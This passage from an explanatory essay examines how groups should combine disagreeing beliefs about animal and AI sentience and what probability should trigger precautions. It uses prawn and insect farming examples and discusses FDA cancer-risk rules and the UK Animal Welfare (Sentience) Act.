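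The farm would pass if Gita and Hugo adopted her probability of 0.1 and gave her values 70 per cent of the weight, which yields +0.11. But unless one of them supplies the probabilities or the values alone, the theorem implies that both will favour some other possible project that fails under their formula. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, note that the result also casts doubt on the usual way of judging financial markets. Two traders with opposite forecasts may both want to make a bet, and under the Pareto principle that bet counts as a gain for society.

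The problem can remain even when people disagree only a little about the probabilities, or admit that they don't know them. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to people with less definite beliefs, and finds that it arises as soon as one person's most plausible belief differs even slightly from the others'. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* shows that a non-dictatorial rule can come close to respecting unanimity if people's values are similar enough.

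Agreeing on a range of probabilities may not be enough either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians who both think an event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would be worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. Neither is willing to say that the status quo, worth 0 to both, is at least as good as the reform, because the reform could be better for Ann if the probability is high and for Bob if it is low. Yet the average value of the reform to the two of them is −20 whether or not the event happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society which always respects this kind of shared reluctance must generally ignore some people's values, even when everyone accepts the same range. This matters for sentience because careful people will often give only a range of probabilities.

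### Restricting the unanimity principle

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) responds by restricting the Pareto principle. It describes two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. The duel has a positive expected value for each man, but the average of their payoffs will be −2 whoever wins. The paper proposes that unanimity should bind society only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the relevant outcomes. Gita and Hugo's shared preference for the farm would not count under this rule, but a shared preference between two flood defences with known failure rates would.

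The restriction removes the impossibility. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a society satisfies the restricted principle exactly when its values are a weighted sum of its members' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, but equal weights lead to the calculation that gave the farm −0.75. Gilboa and colleagues also argue that a ruling party can't use the impossibility as an excuse for not trying to represent the minority, because the impossibility depends on an implausible principle.

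Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, thinks the restriction proposed by Gilboa and colleagues doesn't go far enough, because people can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. Suppose two people both put the chance that farmed insects suffer at 10 per cent. One is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but thinks that farming would hurt them if they did. The other is almost sure that insects are sentient, but thinks that farms rarely hurt them. Under Gilboa and colleagues' principle, the 10 per cent counts as a shared belief, even though the two disagree about both sentience and the effects of farming. Dietrich would respect unanimity only when people assign the same probabilities to everything under consideration.

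Dietrich also requires the group to learn by Bayes' rule, and its preferences to change smoothly as its members' preferences change. If there are at least three possible states of the world, the only rules that meet all these conditions average values linearly and probabilities geometrically. He compares this linear-geometric rule with linear averaging in a version of the duel in which one man may have a better weapon and doesn't much mind dying. Under both rules, the group at first opposes the duel, valuing it at about −0.75. Then everyone learns that the man has no better weapon. With linear averaging, the duel is now worth +0.08 if the group updates its old average, but −0.19 if the two men update first and the group averages again. With the linear-geometric rule, it is worth +0.01 either way.

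A panel can avoid the problem by pooling only once, before the evidence arrives, as it can with linear pooling on its own. Dietrich's argument is strongest for bodies that can't do this because their membership or opinions keep changing, such as a permanent advisory committee. The choice makes no difference for the insect farm, since the geometric average of the odds for 0.1 and 0.9 also gives a probability of 0.5.

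### Is agreement on the policy enough?

A good democratic reply is that citizens vote on laws without having to show that their reasons are sound. If an official forbade the farm because of the averages, she would be relying on a probability that neither Gita nor Hugo believes, and on values neither holds, to impose a rule both reject. It is hard to see what would give her the authority to do that. Mongin largely accepts this reply. He distinguishes the Pareto principle, which an observer uses to judge what is better for society, from democratic sovereignty, on which a decision is legitimate because the people made it. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not one serious enough to call it into question.

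So the vote to permit the farm may be legitimate without being good evidence that the farm is a good idea. This is a limitation because Gita and Hugo would stop agreeing if they learned whether the insects are sentient. Gita would want to close the farm if the insects are sentient, and Hugo would want to close it if they feel nothing.

The reply is also weaker for insects than for duellists. Two adults who both want to fight are mainly risking their own lives, and a liberal might let them. At the farm, the insects bear the worst of the risk but have no vote, so even unanimous agreement among voters doesn't include them. It seems reasonable to hold people's reasons to a higher standard when a decision is mostly about what they owe to others than when it is about their own interests.

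Not all agreement for different reasons is suspect, although Mongin's definition covers all of it. Suppose one person supports stunning prawns because she thinks they are probably sentient, and another supports it because it improves the meat. She puts the probability of sentience at 0.6 and values the rule at +3 if prawns are sentient and −1 if they are not. He puts the probability at 0.1 and values the rule at +1 either way. Averaging their beliefs and values gives the rule an expected value of +0.7, so the calculation supports it too. Their reasons differ but do not conflict, which makes this a much better basis for the "overlapping consensus" that some writers hope for.

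A panel can often tell the two kinds of agreement apart by asking its members when they would want to reconsider. The supporters of stunning could accept a clause that reopens the question if new evidence shows that prawns feel nothing, since the one who wants the rule for the sake of the meat would still want it. Gita would want the farm's licence to lapse if the insects turn out to be sentient, and Hugo would want it to lapse if they don't, so a licence with both clauses would end as soon as anyone found out the answer.

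## How probable must moral status be before precautions are due?

It may be decades before anyone knows whether farmed insects or prawns are sentient, if anyone ever does. In the meantime, a law can set a probability threshold above which a being must receive some consideration or protection. A sensible threshold depends mainly on how bad it would be to leave a sentient being unprotected and how bad it would be to protect one that isn't sentient.

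### What each mistake costs

Suppose a precaution costs K, and prevents harm H if the animal is sentient. Requiring it for an animal that feels nothing wastes K. Omitting it for a sentient animal lets the harm happen but saves the cost, so the net loss is H − K. If the probability of sentience is p, the precaution is worth taking when omitting it has the larger expected loss:

p × (H − K) > (1 − p) × K

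Adding pK to both sides gives pH > K, so the condition is

p > K / H

In the earlier example, stunning cost one unit and prevented suffering worth five, so its threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. Other measures on the same farm have different thresholds. The costs and harms in this table are invented.

| Measure | Cost (K) | Harm prevented if prawns are sentient (H) | Threshold (K/H) | Members with a higher credence |
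|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer lights during handling | 0.02 | 4 | 0.5% | Ada, Ben, Cora |
| More space in the ponds | 4 | 50 | 8% | Ada, Ben |
| Stunning before slaughter | 1 | 5 | 20% | Ada |
| Ban on prawn farming | 80 | 100 | 80% | nobody |

How sure a society must be that prawns are sentient before it acts therefore depends on the measure. Cora should agree to dim the lights even though she thinks prawn sentience almost impossible, and Ada should oppose the ban even though she thinks it more likely than not. An expensive measure can have a lower threshold than a cheaper one if it prevents much more harm, as extra space does here.

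The harm counts only if sentience is enough for moral status. A member who doubts this should multiply her credence in sentience by her credence that sentience is enough, and compare K/H with the product. The products are 0.30 for Ada, 0.09 for Ben and 0.009 for Cora, and using them happens not to change any row of the table.

The thresholds also depend on what farmers already do and how well each measure works. If farmers had already adopted the first three measures, a ban would cost about 75 units more and prevent only the remaining 41 units of harm. K/H would then exceed 1, so the ban would not be worth its cost even if everyone were certain that prawns are sentient. A stunner that works only half the time prevents half as much harm, which raises the threshold for stunning to 40 per cent.

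People who talk about precaution often want something stricter than expected-value reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that paying 1 unit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is ordinary expected-value reasoning, since the probability is above K/H, which is 0.1 per cent. They call a choice distinctively precautionary if it accepts a lower expected value to avoid the worst outcome. Their example is paying 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, where the probability is below K/H, which is 2 per cent. They think the case of Kate Bainbridge needs no such principle, because even a small chance that she was conscious, multiplied by her suffering, outweighed the downside of sedating her.

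A society could decide to be cautious in the stricter sense, but it should be clear about how much extra weight it is giving to the harm. Someone who gives up those 10 units is treating a harm of 500 as if it were at least 1,000. The society also risks counting one consideration twice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that people are currently more likely to overlook minds than to imagine minds that aren't there, partly because whole economies depend on using nonhumans. If he is right, Ben and Cora should raise their credences, but it would be a mistake to lower the threshold as well for the same reason.

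### Some consideration at one in a thousand

In 2023 Sebo and Robert Long proposed a fixed threshold: a being with at least a 0.1 per cent chance of being conscious should get at least some consideration. Here they treat consciousness as a stand-in for moral status. Crossing the threshold does not trigger any particular precaution. They argue that driving home drunk may have only a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone, yet that is reason enough to call a taxi. Similarly, if conscious beings can be harmed, a being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious has a non-negligible chance of being a victim, so people whose decisions affect it should ask what those decisions might do to it. Sebo and Long apply this argument to AI systems that may exist by 2030.

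Sebo told 80,000 Hours that he and Long chose the figure "semi-arbitrarily". They wanted a threshold high enough for sceptics to accept, though they think it should be much lower. Philosophers who would ignore small risks usually set the threshold between one in 10,000 and one in 10 quadrillion, a range that Sebo and Long take from Bradley Monton. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

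Everyone on the prawn panel puts the probability that prawns have moral status above 0.1 per cent. Even Cora puts it at 0.9 per cent. The panel therefore agrees that prawns deserve some consideration, but this does not commit it to stunning them.

The probability that a particular action will cause harm may still fall below the threshold. Sebo and Long imagine a being with a 1 in 40 chance of having moral standing, and an action with a 1 in 40 chance of harming it if it does. The chance that the action harms a being with moral standing is 1 in 1,600, so someone using their threshold could ignore this risk. But she would have to estimate the risk first, and making that estimate is a way of giving the being consideration.

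Confusing whether a being counts with how much it counts can have drastic results. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss a view in Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* that if a harm might occur, people should assume for practical purposes that it will. Sebo is neutral between this view and weighting the harm by its probability. If the panel combined the first view with the 0.1 per cent threshold, prawn suffering would count in full as soon as prawns met the threshold. The ban would then pass, since 100 is more than 80, even if all three members were as sceptical as Cora, who estimates that it would prevent an expected harm of only 1 unit. A very low threshold for consideration is reasonable only if the probability still affects how much the being counts.

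The K/H rule gives some support to a low threshold, because considering a being usually costs little. If an inquiry costs one unit and could lead to a measure that prevents 1,000 units of harm, it is worth holding even when the probability of moral status is 0.1 per cent, provided the people in charge would act on the result.

Most people seem to want far more certainty than Sebo and Long require. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median AI researcher required a probability of 65 per cent, which is 650 times Sebo and Long's figure. On the K/H rule, that makes sense only if the burden of consideration is nearly two-thirds as great as the harm it could prevent. Perhaps some respondents instead reported how sure they would have to be to accept that the system matters morally.

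### Birch's "realistic possibility"

Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions, neither of which sets a minimum probability. The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the being, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions. Birch thinks everyone has their own degree of belief about such cases but that people don't agree on any precise probabilities. He also rejects as arbitrary a single numerical threshold for how far a precaution must reduce a risk.

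Birch uses a range of theories instead of a number. They run from theories on which sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates to theories on which it requires only a midbrain, or something with a similar function, such as the central complex of an insect's brain. Birch asks people to accept that the more inclusive theories have enough evidence behind them to matter in practice, which they can do without believing those theories. Cora could therefore keep her credence of 0.01 and still agree that crabs are sentience candidates.

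Farmed prawns are harder to place. Birch classes the suborder that includes penaeids as an "investigation priority", his term for beings that do not yet qualify for candidature but might after more research, and that human activity affects in ways that could call for precautions. Where no welfare rules exist yet, he would require companies that farm such animals to hold a licence and follow a code of good practice. The second condition for candidature can exclude a being no matter how likely it is to be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that an omnipotent God would fail it, since nobody knows what would harm God. The condition makes sense for complicated precautions, but the panel needs little research to justify one as simple as dimming the lights.

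British government analysts use a yardstick from intelligence assessment that attaches verbal labels to ranges of probability, and "realistic possibility" is its label for roughly 40 to 50 per cent. Birch thinks 40 per cent is far too high a threshold. He also objects to calling 5 per cent a "remote chance", since one in twenty is not that remote. A civil servant who applied the yardstick to Birch's definition would exclude prawns, whose average probability is 24 per cent.

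Birch still wants experts to use some standard when they advise the public, so that words like "likely" have a fixed meaning. The same argument could apply to his own key phrase. Without a number, two expert panels can read the same studies and disagree about whether an animal is a candidate, and it is hard to show that either is wrong. Birch accepts that this could easily happen with insects.

Birch's standard also has to exclude some beings if it is to guide action. In the commentary *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), Lakhany argues that it cannot do this and also stay neutral between theories, as Birch intends. The test case is biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, which Birch counts as reasonable on Lakhany's reading. If biopsychism counts when people decide which beings are candidates, then plants and microbes are candidates and the standard no longer guides action.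 If only scientific evidence of the kind Birch accepts counts, the standard excludes plants but is no longer neutral between theories.

By the start of December 2026, the journal *Animal Sentience* had listed about twenty commentaries on Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), including Lakhany's, but no reply from Birch. He does give an answer of sorts in his book, where he suggests that biopsychists can accept his range of theories for present purposes if they recognise that their own view is speculative, and that they can hope new evidence will widen it. He adds that doctors may lawfully remove organs from registered donors who are brain-dead, and that no court would entertain an objection based on biopsychism.

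The organ donation example is persuasive about what a society can reasonably do, but it does not make Birch's standard neutral. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, who read Birch as putting biopsychism outside the reasonable range, cite scientists who claim evidence for sentience in plants and single cells. They ask why Birch dismisses that work as speculative but accepts theories based on the midbrain. Someone has to judge which evidence is good enough, and a biopsychist may well dispute the judgement. Birch's standard is best understood as neutral among theories whose evidence has been judged good enough, which is a more modest claim than neutrality about consciousness.

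### Average first or vote first?

If a panel does use a number, it has to decide whether to combine its members' credences before or after applying the threshold. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) calls methods that combine them first "crispifying", because they turn a collective probability into a crisp yes or no. The prawn panel's average of 24 per cent exceeds the 20 per cent threshold for stunning, but if each member applies the threshold and then votes, only Ada votes to act. On a different panel, most members could vote to act even though the average is below the threshold.

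| Credences | Average | Average above 20%? | Votes to act | Majority to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.01 | 24% | yes | 1 of 3 | no |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.01 | 17% | no | 2 of 3 | yes |

With an odd number of voters, a majority is above the threshold exactly when the median credence is, so voting gives the same result as pooling by the median. It ignores how far above or below the threshold each person is. By Ada's estimate, stunning has an expected net benefit of 0.60 × 5 − 1 = 2 units, while Ben expects a loss of 0.50 and Cora a loss of 0.95. The average is a gain of about 0.18, but stunning would lose the vote two to one.

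Averaging first therefore seems better when the members agree about K and H and report their credences honestly. If they disagree about K or H, the panel has no single threshold to apply to the average, but each member can still vote using their own. Suppose Ben thinks stunning would prevent 12 units of harm instead of 5. His threshold is then about 8 per cent, below his credence of 10 per cent, so he votes for stunning and it passes by two votes to one.

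The panel must also say which claim the threshold applies to. The probability that prawns are sentient is 24 per cent, which is above the 20 per cent threshold, but the probability that they have moral status is only 18 per cent if the panel pools the reasons and 13 per cent if it pools the conclusions. The harm counts only if prawns have moral status, so the panel should apply the threshold to moral status. It would then reject stunning but still require more space in the ponds.

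A claim can pass a threshold for action without being believed. The panel's average is 24 per cent that prawns are sentient and 76 per cent that they are not. If it believed every claim above 20 per cent, it would believe both. A higher threshold would avoid this contradiction, but linked claims can still produce others. A group with a threshold of 50 per cent might accept at 60 per cent that prawns are sentient, accept at 60 per cent that sentience is enough for moral status, and reject at 36 per cent that both are true.

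*Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (Wang and Kim 2023) shows how hard this is to avoid. Suppose a group's view on each claim must depend only on the members' credences in that claim, and the group must accept everything that follows from what it accepts. Suppose it must also accept any claim that all its members are certain is true, and must not accept any that they are all certain is false. When a group of at least three faces claims with enough logical connections, the only rules that meet these conditions make it believe a claim exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup is completely certain of it. If everyone must count equally, the subgroup is the whole group. Ada, Ben and Cora are not certain of anything here, so under such a rule their panel would have no beliefs about prawns.

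Legislators can avoid the problem by requiring stunning on the ground that the risk is large enough, without declaring that prawns are sentient. The threshold for action can then depend on the stakes. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* suggests that when one claim implies another, the threshold for accepting the first should be at least as high, so that a group never accepts that prawns feel severe pain while withholding judgement on whether they feel pain. That rule is sensible for beliefs, but for precautions the threshold for severe pain should often be lower than the threshold for pain, because H is larger.

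### How many people must agree?

A support threshold is the share of people who must agree before a policy is adopted or blocked. People can easily confuse it with a probability threshold because both are percentages. If a fifth of adults in a survey believe that some AI systems are sentient, that does not mean the probability of AI sentience is 20 per cent.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study which options a society should consent to, given what its members approve. The simplest rule accepts every option that a fixed share of people approve. The share might be 40 per cent in one setting and 90 in another. Dong and colleagues prove that only rules of this form meet four conditions:

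- The verdict on an option does not depend on what people think of the other options.
- Two options that everyone values equally get the same verdict.
- It makes no difference who cast which vote.
- An option never loses consent because another person approves it.

A society that wants to judge each policy separately by one standard can therefore choose only what share of people must approve, and that choice can favour either side. One of three panel members approves of the stunning rule, so it passes if the required share is 30 per cent and fails if it is 40. If Ben and Cora approve of slaughter without stunning and Ada doesn't, a requirement of 90 per cent blocks both options. The society must also decide what happens when no option has enough support. In practice, existing law usually continues, which favours those who are content with it.

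Counting approvals also hides how strongly a minority objects. Dong and colleagues propose a rule under which a group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and rank it low enough. A group that makes up a third of the voters must prefer more than two-thirds of the options to the one it wants to block. Suppose the prawn panel considers four options: no new rule, dimmer lights, stunning and a ban. Cora can block the ban alone because she ranks it below the other three, but she cannot block stunning, which she ranks below only two. The rule looks like a fair compromise between people, but it protects only minorities that vote, so the prawns cannot block the option that is worst for them.

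Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest an amendment to Birch that combines the two kinds of threshold. A species might count as a sentience candidate if more than 20 per cent of academics in relevant fields have a credence above 20 per cent that it is sentient. A survey would then replace a judgement about which theories are respectable. If the prawn panel were the whole field, prawns would qualify because of Ada alone.

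The proposal, made in a footnote, keeps a minority view from being lost in an average. If 21 per cent of a field had a credence of 0.21 that a species is sentient and everyone else had zero, the average would be only about 4 per cent, but the species would qualify. The species would not qualify if everyone had a credence of 0.19, which is awkward because the whole field would think there was nearly a one-in-five chance of sentience.

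Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that the test would need a procedure for choosing the experts and the two figures. The choice of experts could easily decide the result. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, the top quarter of the public gave a probability of at least 25 per cent, so the public would have met a 20/20 test for that claim. The top quarter of researchers started at only 10 per cent, so researchers probably would not have met it. Lakhany's biopsychist would at least have a clear way to gain recognition under the test, by persuading a fifth of the field to take plant sentience seriously.

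### Arbitrary lines and sudden jumps

Risk analysts have argued for decades about *de minimis* rules, which let people ignore risks below some threshold. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) discuss the philosopher Martin Peterson's question of why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001 per cent higher. Peterson answers that the limit is vague, with no sharp line between the risks that are clearly negligible and those that clearly are not. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague limit must depend on the context. A risk of death of one in a trillion per person sounds negligible, but in a population of 10<sup>20</sup> it would mean about a hundred million deaths.

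The K/H rule is less arbitrary because it changes with the stakes, but it still requires a probability estimate. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that the margin of error in any estimate of AI sentience is too wide for anyone to say with confidence which side of a threshold a system is on. This problem is serious for some policies and harmless for others. The panel's credences in prawn sentience range from 1 to 60 per cent, which includes the 20 per cent threshold for stunning but is entirely above the 0.5 per cent threshold for dimmer lights.

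McClelland would first ask whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which he considers an easier question. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so they don't, whether or not they are conscious. The same reasoning could rule out an AI system that lacks the relevant states. But it cannot show that a system with those states is conscious, so a panel considering costly precautions would still need to estimate how likely that is.

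Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* replies differently to the charge of arbitrariness. It separates known chances, such as those in a fair lottery, from credences about what the world is like. Evidence about the world is often too coarse to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, and the essay argues that people may sometimes treat such credences as zero. The cut-off would then be the point below which the evidence can't distinguish between probabilities. This argument suits sentience, where small probabilities are always credences about what the world is like. But an imprecise estimate can be too low as easily as too high, so imprecision alone is not a reason to round down. Imprecision also makes a cut-off of exactly 0.1 per cent hard to apply.

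Another complaint is that a tiny change in probability can produce a large change in what people must do. Under the K/H rule, policy does change suddenly at the threshold, but misjudging a close case makes little difference to the expected outcome. At a probability of 21 per cent, stunning has an expected gain of 0.05 units, and at 19 per cent it has an expected loss of 0.05.

A fixed probability threshold does worse because it treats every chance below it as zero. Rethink Priorities describes a choice between two free missile launchers for use against an asteroid, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of success and the other with half that. A person who rounds both chances down to zero has no reason to pick the better one. A laboratory might also have two equally cheap ways of killing worms that are very unlikely to be sentient. It should obviously use the one that would hurt less. The K/H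 rule gives this result because K is zero, so any probability above zero is enough.

Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, tries to make the jumps smaller by using a series of thresholds. When there is some evidence that an AI system could suffer, developers should avoid needlessly triggering signals it might find unpleasant. With more evidence they should monitor its welfare, and with strong evidence they should need a strong justification for any use that compromises its welfare. Between thresholds, the weight given to the system's welfare rises gradually. Mikeda concludes that base language models call only for documentation and research. Several small jumps are easier to defend than one large one, but the requirements still change abruptly at each threshold. In one version of her scheme, a system moves up a stage when a third type of evidence reaches the lowest level, however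 weak the other two are.

### Small risks that add up

Lundgren and Stefánsson's main objection is that risks which are negligible one by one may not be negligible together. Suppose each town in a country faces a risk below the threshold, but somebody in the country is almost certain to die. If every town ignores its own risk, the country ignores a nearly certain death. To avoid this, a regulator would have to consider the whole population over time and all the other risks it will face. No regulator can do that, and trying would take the effort that the threshold was meant to save.

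The same thing can happen with species. Imagine 2,000 kinds of small invertebrate, each with a 0.05 per cent chance of being sentient. Each is below Sebo and Long's line, so a ministry that examined them one at a time would ignore them all. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one kind is sentient is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)<sup>2000</sup> ≈ 0.63

If the sentience of all 2,000 kinds depends on the same theory of consciousness, either all are sentient or none are, and the probability that any are is still only 0.05 per cent. The expected number of sentient kinds is one whether or not they are related in this way. A threshold for the whole group would therefore give opposite results depending on how the kinds are related, and people disagree about that.

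Aven and Seif defend such thresholds as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). They have a point, because a ministry cannot investigate every species of worm. The K/H rule avoids the problem of adding up, provided the costs and harms for different species add together. A precaution that is worth taking for each species is then worth taking for all of them. But if H is large enough, K/H is close to zero, and a minute credence that bacteria can suffer could outweigh nearly everything else because there are so many of them. Monton's proposal to treat tiny probabilities as zero would prevent this, as would Birch's demand for positive evidence.

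A fixed threshold is therefore most useful for deciding which beings to investigate, and K/H for deciding what to do about them. A ministry that uses a fixed threshold should apply it to broad groups of animals and count the animals each decision affects. It should also keep a record of the groups it sets aside, so it can notice when many small risks have the same cause.

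## How have regulators drawn the line in practice?

Officials rarely publish a probability that a being has moral status. They usually apply a rule that they can check without settling the philosophical question, such as whether an animal is a decapod crustacean (the group that includes crabs, lobsters and prawns) or whether an embryo is more than 14 days old. The table compares four legal lines. The cancer standard protects people, whose moral status is not in dispute, but it shows how a regulator can turn a probability into a test.

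| Line | Who set it | Basis | Probability stated? | What an official checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-causing drug residues in food | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 1977 | Animal experiments | Yes, 1 in 1 million | Whether a laboratory test finds any residue |
| Animals covered by the UK's sentience law | UK Parliament, 2022 | A graded review of the science | No | Whether the animal belongs to a listed group |
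| Research on human embryos | UK Parliament, 1990 | A compromise between moral views | No | The embryo's age and one visible feature |
| Personhood for AI | US state legislatures, from 2022 | Legislators' own judgement | No | Whether the system counts as AI |

### One in a million

In 1961 Nathan Mantel and William Bryan proposed calling a dose of a carcinogen "virtually safe" if it gave a person at most a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer over a lifetime. Nobody can observe a risk that small. Animal experiments typically show risks of about 1 in 10 or more, so Mantel and Bryan fitted a curve to those results and extended it far below the data.

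The FDA needed such a method because US law allowed farmers to use carcinogenic drugs on livestock only if "no residue" reached people's food. Rodricks (2019), in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, recalls that when he worked at the agency, the safety standard in practice was whatever chemists could detect. A potent carcinogen could be legal at a higher level than a weak one because it was harder to find. Better equipment could also tighten the standard without anyone deciding to tighten it. By 1972 chemists could detect aflatoxin, a mould poison found in peanuts, at a tenth of the level the FDA permitted, and a strict detection rule would have meant discarding a large part of some crops.

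*The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* (2026) reproduces extracts from the notices in which the FDA chose the level of cancer risk it would accept from animal drugs. In 1973 the agency proposed 1 in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". In 1977 it settled on 1 in 1 million. It later explained that the 1973 figure had been too limiting for too little benefit to health. It wanted the highest risk that would not significantly increase human cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs. It admitted that choosing between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000 was difficult, and said it had picked the more cautious of the two.

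The current rule, in eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), applies this number through a laboratory test. The FDA uses animal experiments to calculate the concentration of residue that corresponds to a lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million in the test animals. It then chooses a marker, a substance whose level indicates how much harmful residue remains. The drug's maker must supply a test sensitive enough to detect the marker at the corresponding concentration, and the meat passes if the test finds none. Approval of the meat still depends on a detection limit, but the FDA now bases the required sensitivity on the risk.

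The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies the same figure more loosely. Under its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), the EPA presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person, and tries to keep as many people as possible below 1 in 1 million. It considers costs only when pursuing the second goal. Near plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, the highest estimated risk from benzene was 2 in 100,000, twenty times that goal. The EPA still didn't require further controls, which would have cost about $200,000 a year. The plants were causing an estimated one cancer case every 300 years, so even controls that prevented every case would have cost about $60 million per case.

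A ministry could not simply apply the one-in-a-million limit to prawns. The cancer figure is the chance that an exposure will harm someone who certainly matters, while a credence in moral status is the chance that the animal matters at all. Even Cora's credence that prawns have moral status, 0.9 per cent, is nine thousand times the limit. A society that used this standard would probably have to protect nearly every animal, whatever the cost. The FDA chose the number with the usefulness of livestock drugs in mind, so we have no reason to expect it to suit a decision with different costs and harms.

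The EPA also deliberately overestimates the cancer risk by assuming that a person breathes the highest concentration for 24 hours a day for 70 years. There is no obvious equivalent for sentience. If the panel used the most inclusive theory, panpsychism, its upper bound on the probability that prawns are sentient would be 1.

One of the EPA's practices seems worth copying. It gives an estimated risk less weight if the substance is a possible carcinogen than if it is a known one, even when the two estimates are the same. A panel could likewise distinguish a 10 per cent credence based on decades of crab research from one based on a handful of shrimp studies.

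### Grading the evidence

The UK took a different approach to invertebrates. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs commissioned a review from the London School of Economics in 2020, while ministers were preparing a law on animal sentience, according to the department's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). Birch and four colleagues published the review in November 2021.

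They used eight criteria. Three concern the nervous system: whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, whether it has brain regions that integrate information from different senses, and whether the two are connected. The other five concern how the animal responds to injury or threat:

- Painkillers or anaesthetics change its response.
- It weighs the threat of injury against rewards.
- It protects or tends a wound in a flexible way.
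- It learns to avoid harm in ways that go beyond simple habituation.
- It values a painkiller more when it is injured.

The reviewers also recorded how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion. The table gives results from two papers that grew out of the review, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* and *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*. The second paper updates the review.

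| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Description of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True crabs | 5 of 8 | strong |
| Lobsters and crayfish | 3 of 8 | substantial |
| Squid | 5 of 8 | substantial |
| Nautiluses | 1 of 8 | sentience unknown |

(Five criteria earn "strong" for crabs but only "substantial" for squid, so even a careful verbal scale can drift.)

A grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of sentience. Suppose that each criterion an animal meets doubles the odds that it is sentient, and that the criteria are independent. Meeting five criteria would then multiply the odds by 32. Someone who started at 1 per cent would end at 24 per cent, and someone who started at 10 per cent would end at 78 per cent. These two people could accept the same grade for crabs and still disagree about how likely crabs are to be sentient. This makes it easier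 for a committee to agree on a grade, but the minister still has to decide what the grade justifies.

Low grades mostly reflected missing research. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* reports that the review found no clear evidence that any cephalopod or decapod failed a criterion, and that shrimps had barely been studied. Birch and his colleagues therefore advised the government to treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, rather than protect only octopuses and true crabs.

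The government followed this advice but made the findings sound firmer than they were. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, a notice of the report, quotes the animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, as saying "The science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". The report had graded the evidence group by group and did not cover most molluscs, such as snails and mussels.

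The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* covers all vertebrates other than humans, all cephalopods and all decapods. The law is easy to apply because a zoologist can say whether an animal is a decapod, but its list fits the evidence only roughly. It includes nautiluses, which met only one of eight criteria for sentience. It also includes the farmed prawns that Birch, in his later book, places among the animals needing more investigation, but it omits adult insects, which he counts as sentience candidates.

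The Act requires little of ministers. They must maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to how a policy might harm animal welfare. A minister must then respond in Parliament within three months. The government has no duty to carry out the committee's recommendations, as The Conversation's *Lobsters and octopuses have feelings, says new animal welfare bill* pointed out. The recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, and the explanatory notes state that welfare need not take precedence over other considerations.

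So the Act brings prawns into the government's deliberations but does not require anybody to stun them. That makes the wide scope easier to defend, since considering nautiluses takes little effort. If the same list triggered expensive duties for farmers and fishermen, Parliament would need a better argument for including animals that hardly anyone has studied. Ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses agree, but the Act does not specify how good the evidence must be. They cannot use this power to add brain organoids or AI systems.

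### Fourteen days

Scientists in the UK may not keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner. The streak is the first visible sign of the body's head-to-tail axis. It forms around the time an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard it as the start of an individual.

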